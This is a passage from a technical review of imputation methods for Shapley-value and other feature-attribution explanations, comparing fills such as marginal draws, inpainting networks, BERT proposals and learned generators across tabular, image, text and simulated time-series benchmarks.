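TabPFN ran on a GPU and the other methods ran on CPUs, and the Adult experiments used a different machine, so only large differences in speed are meaningful. On Abalone, TabPFN was far faster than VAEAC, but projection pursuit was about as fast as TabPFN with eight passes, and projection pursuit's score was only 3% to 4% higher.

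TabPFN's advantage is greatest on Adult, where the other regressions must train 16,382 models on 30,000 records each. With one pass it scored 0.030, close to the 0.026 that boosted trees reached after 35 days. The surrogate methods that store every masked record ran out of memory because their table would have had 491 million rows.

All these tests compute every coalition, which limits them to 14 features. Olsen and colleagues leave open whether the rankings hold for larger problems.

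### Filling in values that nobody recorded

Analysts also use imputers to fill in missing data before computing Shapley values, which can introduce a separate error. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* examines studies that combine data from several hospitals or monitoring stations, some of which never measured certain features. It estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy across a population, replacing removed features with draws from their marginal distribution.

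The paper's method, FUSHAP, estimates the importances without filling in the missing values. It first computes an estimate from the site with complete records. It then learns how much each record pushes that estimate up or down, and predicts this push from the features that an incomplete site recorded. Comparing the average predicted push at the two sites helps correct for chance variation in the small complete sample.

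The table gives the squared error of the importances, summed over the features, for one model from each test. Each test has 300 complete records and thousands of incomplete ones.

| Method | Simulation, linear model | Beijing air quality, linear model | Alzheimer's patients, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records only | 0.175 | 0.0427 | 7.07 |
| Mean fill, all sites combined | 0.118 | 0.0121 | 21.53 |
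| FUSHAP | 0.052 | 0.0058 | 1.79 |

Filling in the missing values helped in the first two tests but tripled the error in the third. It also did worse than using only the complete records for two of the other three models of the Alzheimer's data. FUSHAP had the lowest error for every model in all three tests.

Mean filling biases the importance estimates because each record keeps its real outcome but lacks the value that helped produce it. If a hospital never measured blood pressure, for example, mean filling would give all its patients the same average value. Revealing this constant to the model wouldn't improve any prediction, so blood pressure would look useless at that hospital. In the simulation, the most important feature is missing from 2,000 of the 6,300 records with known outcomes. If the sites were otherwise alike, mean filling would cut that feature's estimated importance by about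 a third.

When an explanation removes a feature, by contrast, the analyst deliberately hides a real value. The imputer's draws represent uncertainty about that value, and the full coalition still uses the real one. Good draws then give the correct $v(S)$. In the multi-site problem, even the full coalition contains invented values, so a perfect imputer for the removed features would not remove the bias.

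The study doesn't show that a better imputation method would fail. Its simulated features are independent, so the other columns contain no information about a missing one. This explains why MICE did no better than the mean. On the real datasets, the paper reports results only for mean imputation.

If an analyst fills a table's missing values with averages and then trains a conditional imputer on it, the averages weaken the correlations that the imputer learns, so the resulting attributions tend to move towards the marginal ones. VAEAC can avoid this by training directly on the incomplete table.

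## Experiments with image and text generators

Researchers can simulate tables from a known distribution, but nobody can write down the true distribution of the missing part of a photograph or sentence, so they judge image and text explanations by indirect tests. In a deletion test, they remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's output or accuracy falls. They have to replace the removed features with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best. In a localisation test, they check whether the highlighted pixels match a box that people drew around the object.

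### Patches sampled from their surroundings

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, brought conditional imputation to photographs with their version of Prediction Difference Analysis. They slide a window of 10 by 10 pixels across the image and assume that the 14-by-14 patch around it follows a Gaussian distribution. The border pixels then determine a distribution for the pixels inside the window. They draw ten fills, average the classifier's outputs and record the change in log odds,

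$$\log_2\frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $p$ is the original probability of the class and $q$ is the average after filling. A fall from 90% to 60% scores 2.6. Each pixel's attribution is the average score of the windows that covered it.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared this conditional imputation with marginal imputation, which copied patches from the same position in other photographs, and judged the results by eye. For pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, the conditional attributions were more concentrated on the object, while the marginal ones also highlighted pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. They intended this difference, since with conditional imputation a pixel is highlighted only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from the pixels around it. They reported no quantitative comparison with grey or blurred patches, and each image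 took 20 to 70 minutes to process.

### Filling regions with an inpainting network

A Gaussian can fill in a patch of sky but not a bird's beak. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) replaced it with an inpainting network, which learns from many photographs to fill holes of any shape. They also searched for a whole region at once instead of scoring patches one by one. Every pixel starts with a 50% probability of being kept. The search draws random masks using these probabilities, fills the hidden pixels, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. After about a minute, the adjusted probabilities become the attributions.

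The search can look for the smallest region whose removal changes the classification, or for the smallest region that preserves it when everything else is filled in. Chang and colleagues used the second version for their main results. The first produced more stray marks, probably because odd pixels can lower the probability of a class in many ways. They ran the same search with six fill-in methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

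| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Inpainting network | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Lower is better in both columns. The inpainting network has the best score on the saliency metric but the worst on the localisation test. The saliency metric crops the image to the highlighted region and gives better scores to small crops that the classifier still recognises, which is close to what the search optimises. The localisation test requires a box around the whole object. Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that a compact explanation needn't cover the whole object, but a fixed box in the centre of every image had an error of only 46.9%. These results therefore support the claim that better fills give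 more compact explanations, but provide little evidence about whether the explanations are more accurate.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found that the preserving search often leaves only the object. The network must then fill in the background, which it never learned to do, so it adds feathers and beaks to the scenery. They used the same inpainter to remove objects instead, and added it to three explainers. One existing explainer slides a grey patch across the image, and another, LIME, greys out random groups of pixels. The third, MP2, is their variant of an earlier method and blurs a growing region until the class probability falls to chance.

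| Explainer | Localisation error, original fill | Localisation error, inpainting | Deletion score, original fill | Deletion score, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch (grey) | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME (grey) | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 (blur) | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The deletion score is the average class probability as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so lower is again better. The localisation gains are small. For MP2, the difference is about seven of the 2,000 images. The deletion results are more convincing because the test replaces removed pixels with zero, the same grey that the first two explainers use. Any bias from this choice should therefore have favoured the original versions.

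Agarwal and Nguyen also hid the entire bird in 1,000 photographs and ran a classifier on what remained. It still named the right species in 26.4% of the blurred images, 13.3% of the grey ones and 8.9% of the inpainted ones, compared with 92.3% of the originals. Blur fails to remove the bird. Accuracy was lowest with random noise, at 4.4%, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that a fill is realistic. Some of the correct answers on inpainted images may be legitimate inferences from the background, since a lake makes a duck more likely than a parrot.

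### What blank patches do to a classifier

The grey fills did worse partly because the classifier reacted to the grey itself. In Agarwal and Nguyen's runs of LIME, the classifier put about a fifth of the partly greyed images into three of the 1,000 categories: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-wood.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the same effect with black patches on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, even when the patches covered unimportant parts of the image. In a deletion test, removing features in the order LIME ranked them changed the network's predictions no faster than removing them in random order. A vision transformer treats an image as a set of patches, so it can leave some out. When patches were removed this way, LIME's explanations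 of the transformer did clearly better than random ones.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) confirmed that blank fills also make tests of explanation methods unreliable. It compared common explanation methods with randomly chosen pixels on four classifiers. Tests that deleted pixels often failed to distinguish real explanations from random ones on all four, and tests that used mean-colour fills often failed on the three convolutional networks. The paper's own test masks the 10% to 50% of the image that an explanation ranks highest, then uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to fill the gap with the classifier's second-choice class. An explanation scores well if the classifier then switches to that class. This test distinguished real explanations from random ones, and its ranking of methods agreed better with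 people's preferences.

The prompt for these fills names a class that the rest of the image may make unlikely, so they are not draws from the conditional distribution. They are suitable for comparing two classes, but not for estimating $v(S)$. But ordinary inpainting often redraws the original object, and naming another class prevents this. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid part of a freight car with a grey patch, the predicted probability of "freight car" fell from 83% to 39%. It fell less with the inpainter, which completed the car.

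### Averaging over a language model's proposals

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied the idea to text with BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. They hide one word, fill the gap with each word to which BERT gives a probability above 0.001%, and run the classifier on each resulting sentence. The average output, weighted by BERT's probabilities, estimates the prediction without the hidden word. This takes about 791 runs per word, compared with 30,522 for BERT's full vocabulary.

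In the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers the probability of a positive verdict from 97.9% to 89.0%, so the comma would appear important in an explanation based on padding. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability to 45.7%, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.2%, so it lowers the average over BERT's replacements by a tenth of a percentage point.

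Across 500 explanations, words that people had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053 when BERT filled in the removed words and 0.175 when padding replaced them. BERT's fills also did best on a deletion test, where lower scores are better. They scored 0.497, compared with 0.517 for a symbol that marks unknown words and 0.528 for padding.

Kim and colleagues then trained BERT further on movie reviews. In their example sentences, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They considered this an improvement, since neither word expresses an opinion. But the further training also makes BERT predict "film" and "movie" more often, which lowers their scores regardless of how the classifier uses them.

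### When the generator guesses the removed word

Suppose the generator gives the original word a probability of $p$. That share of the average is the original prediction $f(x)$, and the rest comes from other words, whose average output we can call $\bar f$. The change in the prediction is then

$$f(x) - \bigl[p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,\bar f\,\bigr] = (1-p)\bigl(f(x)-\bar f\,\bigr).$$

If the imputer gives the original word a probability $p$ close to 1, the word's score is close to zero even if the classifier depends on it completely. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) give the example of "hot air balloons". With the other two words visible, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 99.97%. The score for "hot" stayed near zero each of the three times they randomised the classifier's last layer.

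BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time in movie reviews, 59% in pairs of short sentences and 65% in longer passages. When the guess was right, BERT had given it an average probability of 81% to 86%. Pham and colleagues conclude that the score of a correctly guessed word can't exceed about 0.19. But that limit applies to differences in probability, and both papers report log odds. If a prediction falls from 99% to 80%, the probability changes by 0.19 but the log odds change by 4.6, which is a large score. A word's score is therefore certain to be near zero only if BERT gives that word a probability close to 100%.

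Pham and colleagues also repeated the deletion test and added a comparison with a simpler method that Kim and colleagues had left out, which deletes the word and joins the text on either side. Lower scores are better.

| How the test removes words | Reviews, BERT fills | Reviews, deletion | Sentence pairs, BERT fills | Sentence pairs, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
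| Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each explanation scores best on the test that fills in removed features the same way it does. The earlier result favoring BERT's fills is therefore weak evidence, as is the pixel-removal test by Chang and colleagues, which used the inpainter from their best method.

To avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues removed the top-ranked words from the movie reviews and retrained the classifier. If the explanation found the words that matter, the new classifier should do badly. With 10% of words removed, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% for explanations based on deletion and to 76.2% for those based on BERT. The other differences were too small to be reliable. Explanations based on deletion also agreed better with the words that people had highlighted.

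BERT helped when an explainer removed many words at once. LIME hides about half the sentence in each sample, which cut the classifier's accuracy on reviews by 16 points, while deleting a single word cut it by less than four. Filling LIME's gaps with BERT gave better explanations in the retraining tests. With 30% of words removed, accuracy fell to 70.8%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary LIME. Realistic fills seem to be worth using when removing the words would otherwise leave a badly broken sentence.

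### Training the classifier on masked inputs

A classifier trained on incomplete sentences does not need a generator to fill in removed words. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random.

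The reason given for the new training is that an ordinary classifier has never learned what a mask symbol means. Its output on masked inputs depends partly on the random seed used in training, so an explanation that uses masks partly reflects that seed. After the new training, accuracy on complete inputs was only 0.7 points lower on average across six datasets. Accuracy on inputs with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points, and the method of removal hardly mattered any more.

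For ordinary classifiers, Hase and colleagues found that averaging over a generator's proposals was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best plain removal, which used a mask symbol or blocked the model's attention to the missing words. If the generator and the classifier both gave the true probabilities, no method could predict better from the remaining words than this average, so the shortfall suggests errors in one or both. The generator, BERT, is a likely source because these tests removed up to 80% of the words. Kim and colleagues stopped their deletion test at 20% because they expected BERT's guesses to get worse beyond that.

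Jain and colleagues found that the same kind of training works for images. When they retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable. Like SHAPformer, this approach doesn't help explain a model already in use, but surrogate regression is an alternative in that case.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged. They replace the model's raw class scores $z$ on a masked input with $Wz + b$, with $W$ and $b$ chosen to predict the model's answer on the complete input. For a diagnosis with two possible answers, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total. On medical images, questions and tables, they report that this matches or beats retraining and more realistic fills. The correction can undo a general drift towards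 "healthy" caused by black patches, but it adjusts only the final scores, so it can't recover a tumour that the network missed because of the patches.

Recent work on language models also tends to avoid generators. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the removed words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces them with "[MASK]" and describes this as free of off-distribution artefacts. This claim is doubtful for a model that never trained with the symbol. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a model that learned to fill in masked words at every position, so the symbol does mean "no information here". It argues that models trained only to continue a text have no such symbol.

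### Whether accurate restoration is an error

The near-zero score for "hot" is correct under the conditional value function. If the other words already settle that the missing word is "hot", learning it changes nothing, whichever classifier we explain, so the score stayed near zero after the layer was randomised. The score is wrong only if we take it to show which words the classifier responds to. Zintgraf and colleagues accepted such scores when they required a pixel to be hard to predict, while Pham and colleagues treat them as a flaw because they want to know what the classifier uses.

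Removing one word at a time makes the effect more extreme than the value function alone would. If "stepping" and "stone" can each be predicted from the other, both score zero even when the classifier depends on the pair, as happens with the two inputs of the "A or B" model. The Shapley formula would give both words credit. BERT's fills may have done poorly in the retraining test because two words that predict each other both get low scores and stay in the text, where the retrained classifier can still use them.

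Restoration becomes an error when the generator is more certain than the context justifies. When it gives words a probability of 80%, it should be right about 80% of the time. A generator that has memorised the reviews would fail this check, and its scores would be too low even for the conditional question. Using only the generator's best guess, as Pham and colleagues did in LIME to save time, has a similar effect because it treats a word with a probability of 60% as certain. An inpainter that returns a single image for each gap has the same problem.

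Training the classifier on masked inputs doesn't remove the effect either. If "hot" is often masked in "hot air balloons" during training, the classifier can learn to treat "air balloons" as the full phrase. Hiding "hot" then changes its output very little, so the word again gets a score near zero, even without a generator.

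## Experiments on simulated time series

Simulated time series let researchers test explanations against a known answer, which they lack for images and text because nobody can list the pixels or words that a trained classifier uses. They write a rule that turns readings into labels, train a network on the resulting data, and check whether an explanation picks out the readings in the rule.

### FIT's three simulations

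In 2020, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on three kinds of simulated data, each with three series:

- Spike: each series runs for 80 steps, with sudden spikes at random times. The label is 0 until the first spike in one chosen series and 1 afterwards, so only one of the 240 readings matters.
- State: the series switch between two hidden states. In one state the label depends only on one series, and in the other state it depends only on another.
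- Switch-Feature: there are three hidden states, and a different series drives the label in each. The values follow smoother curves than in the State data.

In the State data, the ground truth marks a reading as important only if it belongs to the series driving the label and occurs when the state changes. The Switch-Feature test also checks whether explanations identify the driving series at these moments.

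Two measures compare an explanation's scores with the answer key. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen important reading scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so guessing gives 0.5.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is stricter than AUROC when important readings are rare. At each point down the ranking from the highest score, precision is the share of readings so far that are important, and recall is the share of all important readings found so far. AUPRC averages precision over the levels of recall, and guessing gives roughly the share of readings that are important. Leung and colleagues illustrate the difference with one important reading among 240. If it ranks fourth, the AUROC is 0.987 but the AUPRC is 0.125. Precision at that point is 1/4, and the AUPRC is half of that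 because the curve rises in a straight line from zero.

The table compares FIT with two alternatives. One replaces each reading with draws from that feature's overall distribution. The other, integrated gradients, adds up the network's gradients as the input moves from zero to its real value, without using an imputer.

| Data | Measure | FIT | Draws from overall distribution | Integrated gradients |
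|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | AUROC | 0.968 | 0.942 | 0.926 |
| Spike | AUPRC | 0.866 | 0.932 | 0.671 |
| State | AUROC | 0.798 | 0.554 | 0.565 |
| State | AUPRC | 0.171 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| Switch-Feature | AUROC | 0.720 | 0.590 | 0.545 |
| Switch-Feature | AUPRC | 0.159 | 0.048 | 0.045 |

On the Spike data, the simple draws have a better AUPRC than the learned generator. Spikes are so rare that almost any replacement removes them, and the three series are independent, so a learned generator offers little advantage.

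FIT is far ahead on the other two datasets, but the State answer key favors its way of scoring. The label depends on the relevant series at every step of a state, yet the key counts only the reading at the change as important. FIT measures how well new readings explain a change in the prediction, so it tends to pick out these readings. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that the gradient methods found the right series but marked it throughout the state. Those marks may describe the network correctly, but they count as mistakes under the key.

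One experiment kept FIT's score and changed only how removed features were filled in, to measure how much the imputer contributed. The results with the learned generator match those for the Switch-Feature data, so the experiment probably used that dataset.

| Fill | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned recurrent generator | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Last value carried forward | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.03 |

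This is the most direct evidence from these simulations that a learned imputer can improve an explanation, because only the imputer changed. However, both simpler fills supply a single value, while the generator supplies several draws, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of conditioning on the past from the benefit of averaging over draws.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, also point out that a network trained on simulated data may not rely on the planted readings, in which case an explanation that describes the network correctly would score badly. Repeating the Spike test with newly trained networks gave quite different results for some methods. DeepLIFT, another gradient method, had an AUPRC of 0.520 in the FIT paper and 0.887 when Leung and colleagues ran it. The AUPRC for replacing readings with uniform random values fell from 0.894 to 0.187. Replacing them with draws from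 the overall distribution still scored higher than FIT, at 0.944 compared with 0.803.

### A spike with a delayed effect

Leung and colleagues added a version of the Spike data in which the label changes two steps after the spike. The spike is still the only important reading.

| Method | AUPRC, immediate effect | AUPRC, delayed effect | Average rank of the spike, delayed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
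| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 167.6 |
| Draws from overall distribution | 0.944 | 0.005 | 26.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 1.3 |

A random ordering of the 240 readings would give the spike an average rank of about 120, so FIT did worse than chance. FIT holds past readings fixed, and the spike is already in the past by the time the prediction changes, so even a perfect generator would not help. The imputer is not the cause, because FIT and WinIT both fill in removed values with recurrent generators.

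WinIT's own results support this explanation. Its accuracy rose substantially as Leung and colleagues lengthened its window from one step to three, and levelled off with longer windows. Three steps are just enough to cover the spike and the two-step delay. DeepLIFT, which uses no imputer, also found most of the delayed spikes.

On the State data, the ranking depended on how AUPRC was computed. Dynamask, a method from Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar that learns which readings to blur, had an AUPRC of 0.278, ahead of WinIT at 0.260 and FIT at 0.230. But Dynamask gives almost every reading a score of 0 or 1, so many readings tie and its precision–recall curve has few points. Its result depends on joining those points with straight lines. Without the lines, Dynamask's AUPRC falls to 0.038, while WinIT's stays at 0.260.

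### Three forecasting models with known formulas

If the researcher writes the model as a formula, there is no doubt about what it uses. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a paper from July, takes this approach with three small forecasting models. Each predicts the next value of a series from an earlier value $x_1$ and the latest value $x_2$:

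$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

For the first two models, $x_2$ equals $\delta x_1$ plus random noise. For the third, $x_2$ equals $\delta x_1$ exactly. The bracket is then always zero on real data, so $f_3$ makes the same forecasts as $f_1$. According to the paper, $x_1$ should get credit only under $f_2$. The table shows each method's overall score for $x_1$.

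| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by the paper | 0 | Above 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP's 0.20 under $f_3$ comes from marginal imputation, which pairs an $x_1$ from one series with an $x_2$ from another, so the bracket is no longer zero. Marginal imputation gives $x_1$ an attribution of $-\gamma\delta$ times its deviation from its mean. The paper's gradient results imply that $\gamma\delta$ is 0.25. If $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, its average absolute deviation is 0.80, which makes the average size of the attribution 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20.

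The score therefore describes the formula accurately. As with the models $2x_1$ and $5x_1 - 3x_2$, it is false credit only if an explanation should depend solely on how the model behaves on real data.

Conditional imputation would not give the expected answers either. For values with a mean of zero, it gives $x_1$ an attribution of $\tfrac12\beta\delta x_1$ under $f_1$, because the earlier value helps predict the latest one. Under $f_3$, it splits the credit equally between the two inputs. A proof sketch in the paper is right that conditional Shapley values wrongly credit $x_1$ under $f_1$, but it is mistaken in saying that marginal Shapley values do too. Marginal imputation gives an unused input an attribution of exactly zero, which matches the 0.00 in the table.

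The paper's own rule also has a problem with $f_3$. It requires zero credit for any input that adds no information once the other inputs are known. When $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$, each value determines the other, so both get zero credit even though the forecast varies.

FIT and WinIT correctly give $x_1$ zero credit under $f_3$, but they also give it zero under $f_2$, where it has a real effect. A method that always returned zero would get the same results for $x_1$. FIT's zeros are expected because $x_1$, like the delayed spike, arrived before the latest reading.

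WinIT's zeros are harder to explain. If $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, and $x_1$ and the noise are standard normal, WinIT's formula with an ideal generator and a two-step window gives $x_1$ an average score of 0.33 for the final forecast under $f_2$. The score is 0.09 even under $f_1$, because WinIT gives the earlier reading credit for shared information. The reported zeros probably come from how the paper applied WinIT, for example with too short a window. The paper considers FIT, WinIT and Dynamask the most promising starting points, but these results give little support for that.

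### Exact attributions for trained networks

In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) calculate the correct attributions for trained networks, so they don't have to assume that a network learned a planted rule. Their benchmark has five simulated datasets of moving joints with three coordinates each. The correlations between joints and between time steps vary.

| Dataset | Joints | Links between joints | Pattern over time |
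|---|---|---|---|
| gauss | 5 | Weak | Correlation fades with time |
| burr (heavy-tailed) | 5 | Weak | Correlation fades with time |
| skeleton | 17 | Strong | Correlation fades with time |
| gait | 17 | None | Periodic |
| skel+gait | 17 | Strong | Periodic |

The networks must sort sequences into three classes according to the average position of the first joint. Papillon and colleagues trained three types of network on each dataset: a small one that receives only the average of each time window, a convolutional network and a transformer. They excluded two convolutional networks from the averaged results because those networks had memorised the periodic training data. One classified 94% of its training sequences correctly but only 37% of new ones, close to the one in three expected from guessing.

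Since Papillon and colleagues chose the distributions, they can calculate the exact mean of the hidden values given the visible ones. The Gaussian formulas give this mean directly, while the heavy-tailed data require one more integral per hidden value. The marginal means are all zero. For each coalition, the researchers fill the gaps with either the conditional or the marginal means and run the network once. They then apply the Shapley formula to the outputs, which gives one set of correct attributions for each type of mean.

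These attributions are exact for Papillon and colleagues' definition but not for the standard conditional Shapley value, because the network runs once with average values filled in for the removed features instead of once for each draw of those values.

The error is one minus the correlation between the estimated and correct attributions of a sequence. An error of 0 means the patterns match perfectly, and 1 means there is no correlation. The error doesn't depend on the overall size of the attributions, so doubling all of them has no effect.

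An analyst can ask which time windows mattered, which joints mattered, or which joints mattered in which windows. The next table gives the errors for time windows. Each sequence has four or five windows. The exact sampler draws fills from the true conditional distribution.

| Imputer | gauss | skeleton | burr | gait | skel+gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
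| Gaussian imputer | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| VAEAC | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Flow matching | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Exact sampler | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Flow matching turns random noise into a sequence in small steps, much like a diffusion model. Both it and this version of VAEAC use transformers. The benchmark has no recurrent imputer, so its results are only indirect evidence about the generators in FIT and WinIT.

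### How VAEAC can beat the exact sampler

On the three non-periodic datasets, VAEAC has a smaller error than draws from the true distribution. This is possible because the benchmark averages five fills from each random imputer and runs the network once on that average. The correct attributions use the exact mean, so any scatter in the average counts as error.

In the earlier autoregressive series, a missing value one step after a known value of 1 has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The average of five exact draws typically differs from 0.9 by 0.19. An imputer with the right mean but half the spread typically differs by only 0.10, and one that always returned 0.9 would have no error. Imputers that understate their uncertainty therefore score better on this benchmark, so Papillon and colleagues describe the exact sampler as a reference and not a lower limit.

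VAEAC's draws may well be too similar to each other. The paper describes the imputer as drawing a random latent vector and using the decoder's output, but doesn't mention adding the decoder's own noise. Leaving out that noise would help on the benchmark but harm an ordinary estimate of $v(S)$, which depends on the full spread of the missing values. VAEAC's low errors therefore show that it predicts the conditional mean well on these datasets, but not that it has learned the distribution.

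The errors of marginal draws have a similar explanation. The exact marginal fill is zero, and KernelSHAP with a zero fill has an error of 0.00 on all five datasets. The average of five values copied from other sequences typically differs from zero by about 0.45 if the values have a standard deviation of 1. The marginal errors of 0.28 to 0.41 on the non-periodic data are therefore sampling noise, which more draws would reduce.

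Error also comes from sources other than the fill. WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP, two versions of SHAP for time series, also fill gaps with zero, and their errors on the non-periodic datasets range from 0.29 to 0.71. Zero is the correct marginal fill for these datasets, so the errors should come from how the methods group time steps and estimate the Shapley values.

### Periodic data and the choice of units

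All three imperfect conditional imputers did badly when Papillon and colleagues used them to rank time windows in periodic data. In a regular walk, for example, every window shows much the same movement, so a missing window can largely be inferred from the others. Conditional imputation should therefore give all the windows similar attributions. The correct conditional attributions within a sequence had a spread of only 0.05 to 0.06 on the periodic datasets, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 on the others.

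A small error is then enough to scramble the ranking. The three imputers had average errors of 0.09 to 0.16 relative to the correct attributions, larger than the differences between the windows. The exact sampler had an error of about 0.05 and still recovered much of the pattern. Marginal imputation avoids the problem because it ignores the information in the other windows, and its correct attributions kept a spread of 0.14 to 0.23.

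Explaining joints instead of windows restored the differences. Hiding a joint for the whole sequence removes all its repetitions at once, and the label depends directly on only one joint. These are the errors with joints as the units:

| Imputer | gauss | skeleton | burr | gait | skel+gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian imputer | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
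| VAEAC | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Flow matching | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Exact sampler | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

VAEAC's error on skel+gait falls from 0.87 to 0.22 with the same trained imputer. Papillon and colleagues conclude that the choice of units matters more than the choice of imputer. This is true for conditional imputation on the periodic data, where the windows are so similar that ranking them would not be useful even with any realistic improvement to the imputer.

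The other three datasets don't support it, because switching from windows to joints changed VAEAC's error by only 0.03 to 0.07, while replacing VAEAC with flow matching raised the error for windows by 0.19 to 0.29. An analyst should choose the units first in any case, because they determine what the explanation is about. For example, a doctor who asks which part of a patient's body moves abnormally can't use a ranking of time windows, however accurate.

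Smaller units give more detail but make the correct attributions harder to calculate. Splitting 17 joints into four windows each gives 68 units and about $3 \times 10^{20}$ coalitions, so Papillon and colleagues had to estimate the correct attributions from a sample of coalitions. On the skeleton data, two estimates from different samples of 8,192 coalitions differed by 0.12 on the same error scale. With 32,768 coalitions each, they differed by 0.03. At this level of detail, the errors of VAEAC and marginal draws were within 0.005 of each other on the skeleton and burr data, too small a difference to say which was better.

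### Grading each method against its own target

Earlier simulations, including those by Aas and colleagues and by Olsen and colleagues, compared every method with the conditional attributions. Papillon and colleagues instead compare marginal methods with the marginal attributions and conditional methods with the conditional ones.

The zero fill gives the exact marginal attributions, but its errors against the conditional attributions for time windows are 0.25, 0.28 and 0.23 on gauss, skeleton and burr. The Gaussian imputer's errors are almost the same, although it makes mistakes in estimating its target and the zero fill makes none. The two kinds of attribution differ more in the most detailed explanations, which split joints into windows and raise the zero fill's errors against the conditional attributions to between 0.31 and 0.33.

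Scoring imputers against separate targets also has a drawback, because the results don't show which kind of imputation an analyst should use. On the gauss data, VAEAC's 0.12 and the marginal draws' 0.36 show only that VAEAC came closer to its own target with five draws than the marginal draws did to theirs.

It can also be unclear which attributions a method should be graded against. Papillon and colleagues grade copying from similar sequences against the marginal attributions, although Aas and colleagues designed the method to approximate conditional imputation. It did worse than marginal draws in all 15 combinations of dataset and units. Grading it against the conditional attributions wouldn't have made it better than marginal draws for time windows on the non-periodic data, where its errors were 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.38 to 0.52 for marginal draws. There were probably too few similar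 sequences, since even the gauss data have 240 numbers per sequence and the imputer could copy from only about 200 sequences.

The same difficulty arises when a test scores explanations by removing parts of the series. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains a prediction by region, such as one wave of a heartbeat, and uses a generator to replace the regions it removes. On 30 simulated series, its method scored 0.872 for faithfulness when the test also used generated fills, and −0.184 when the test used off-distribution fills. One of the older methods in the comparison scored −0.298 with generated fills and 0.548 with off-distribution fills. Each method scored higher than the other when the test's fills resembled its own, as with BERT's fills and plain deletion in the text experiments.

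## Tests on real time series, where the true attributions are unknown

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real hospital chart or heartbeat recording, so researchers grade explanations of real series mainly with deletion tests, as they do for images and text.

### Why deletion tests are circular

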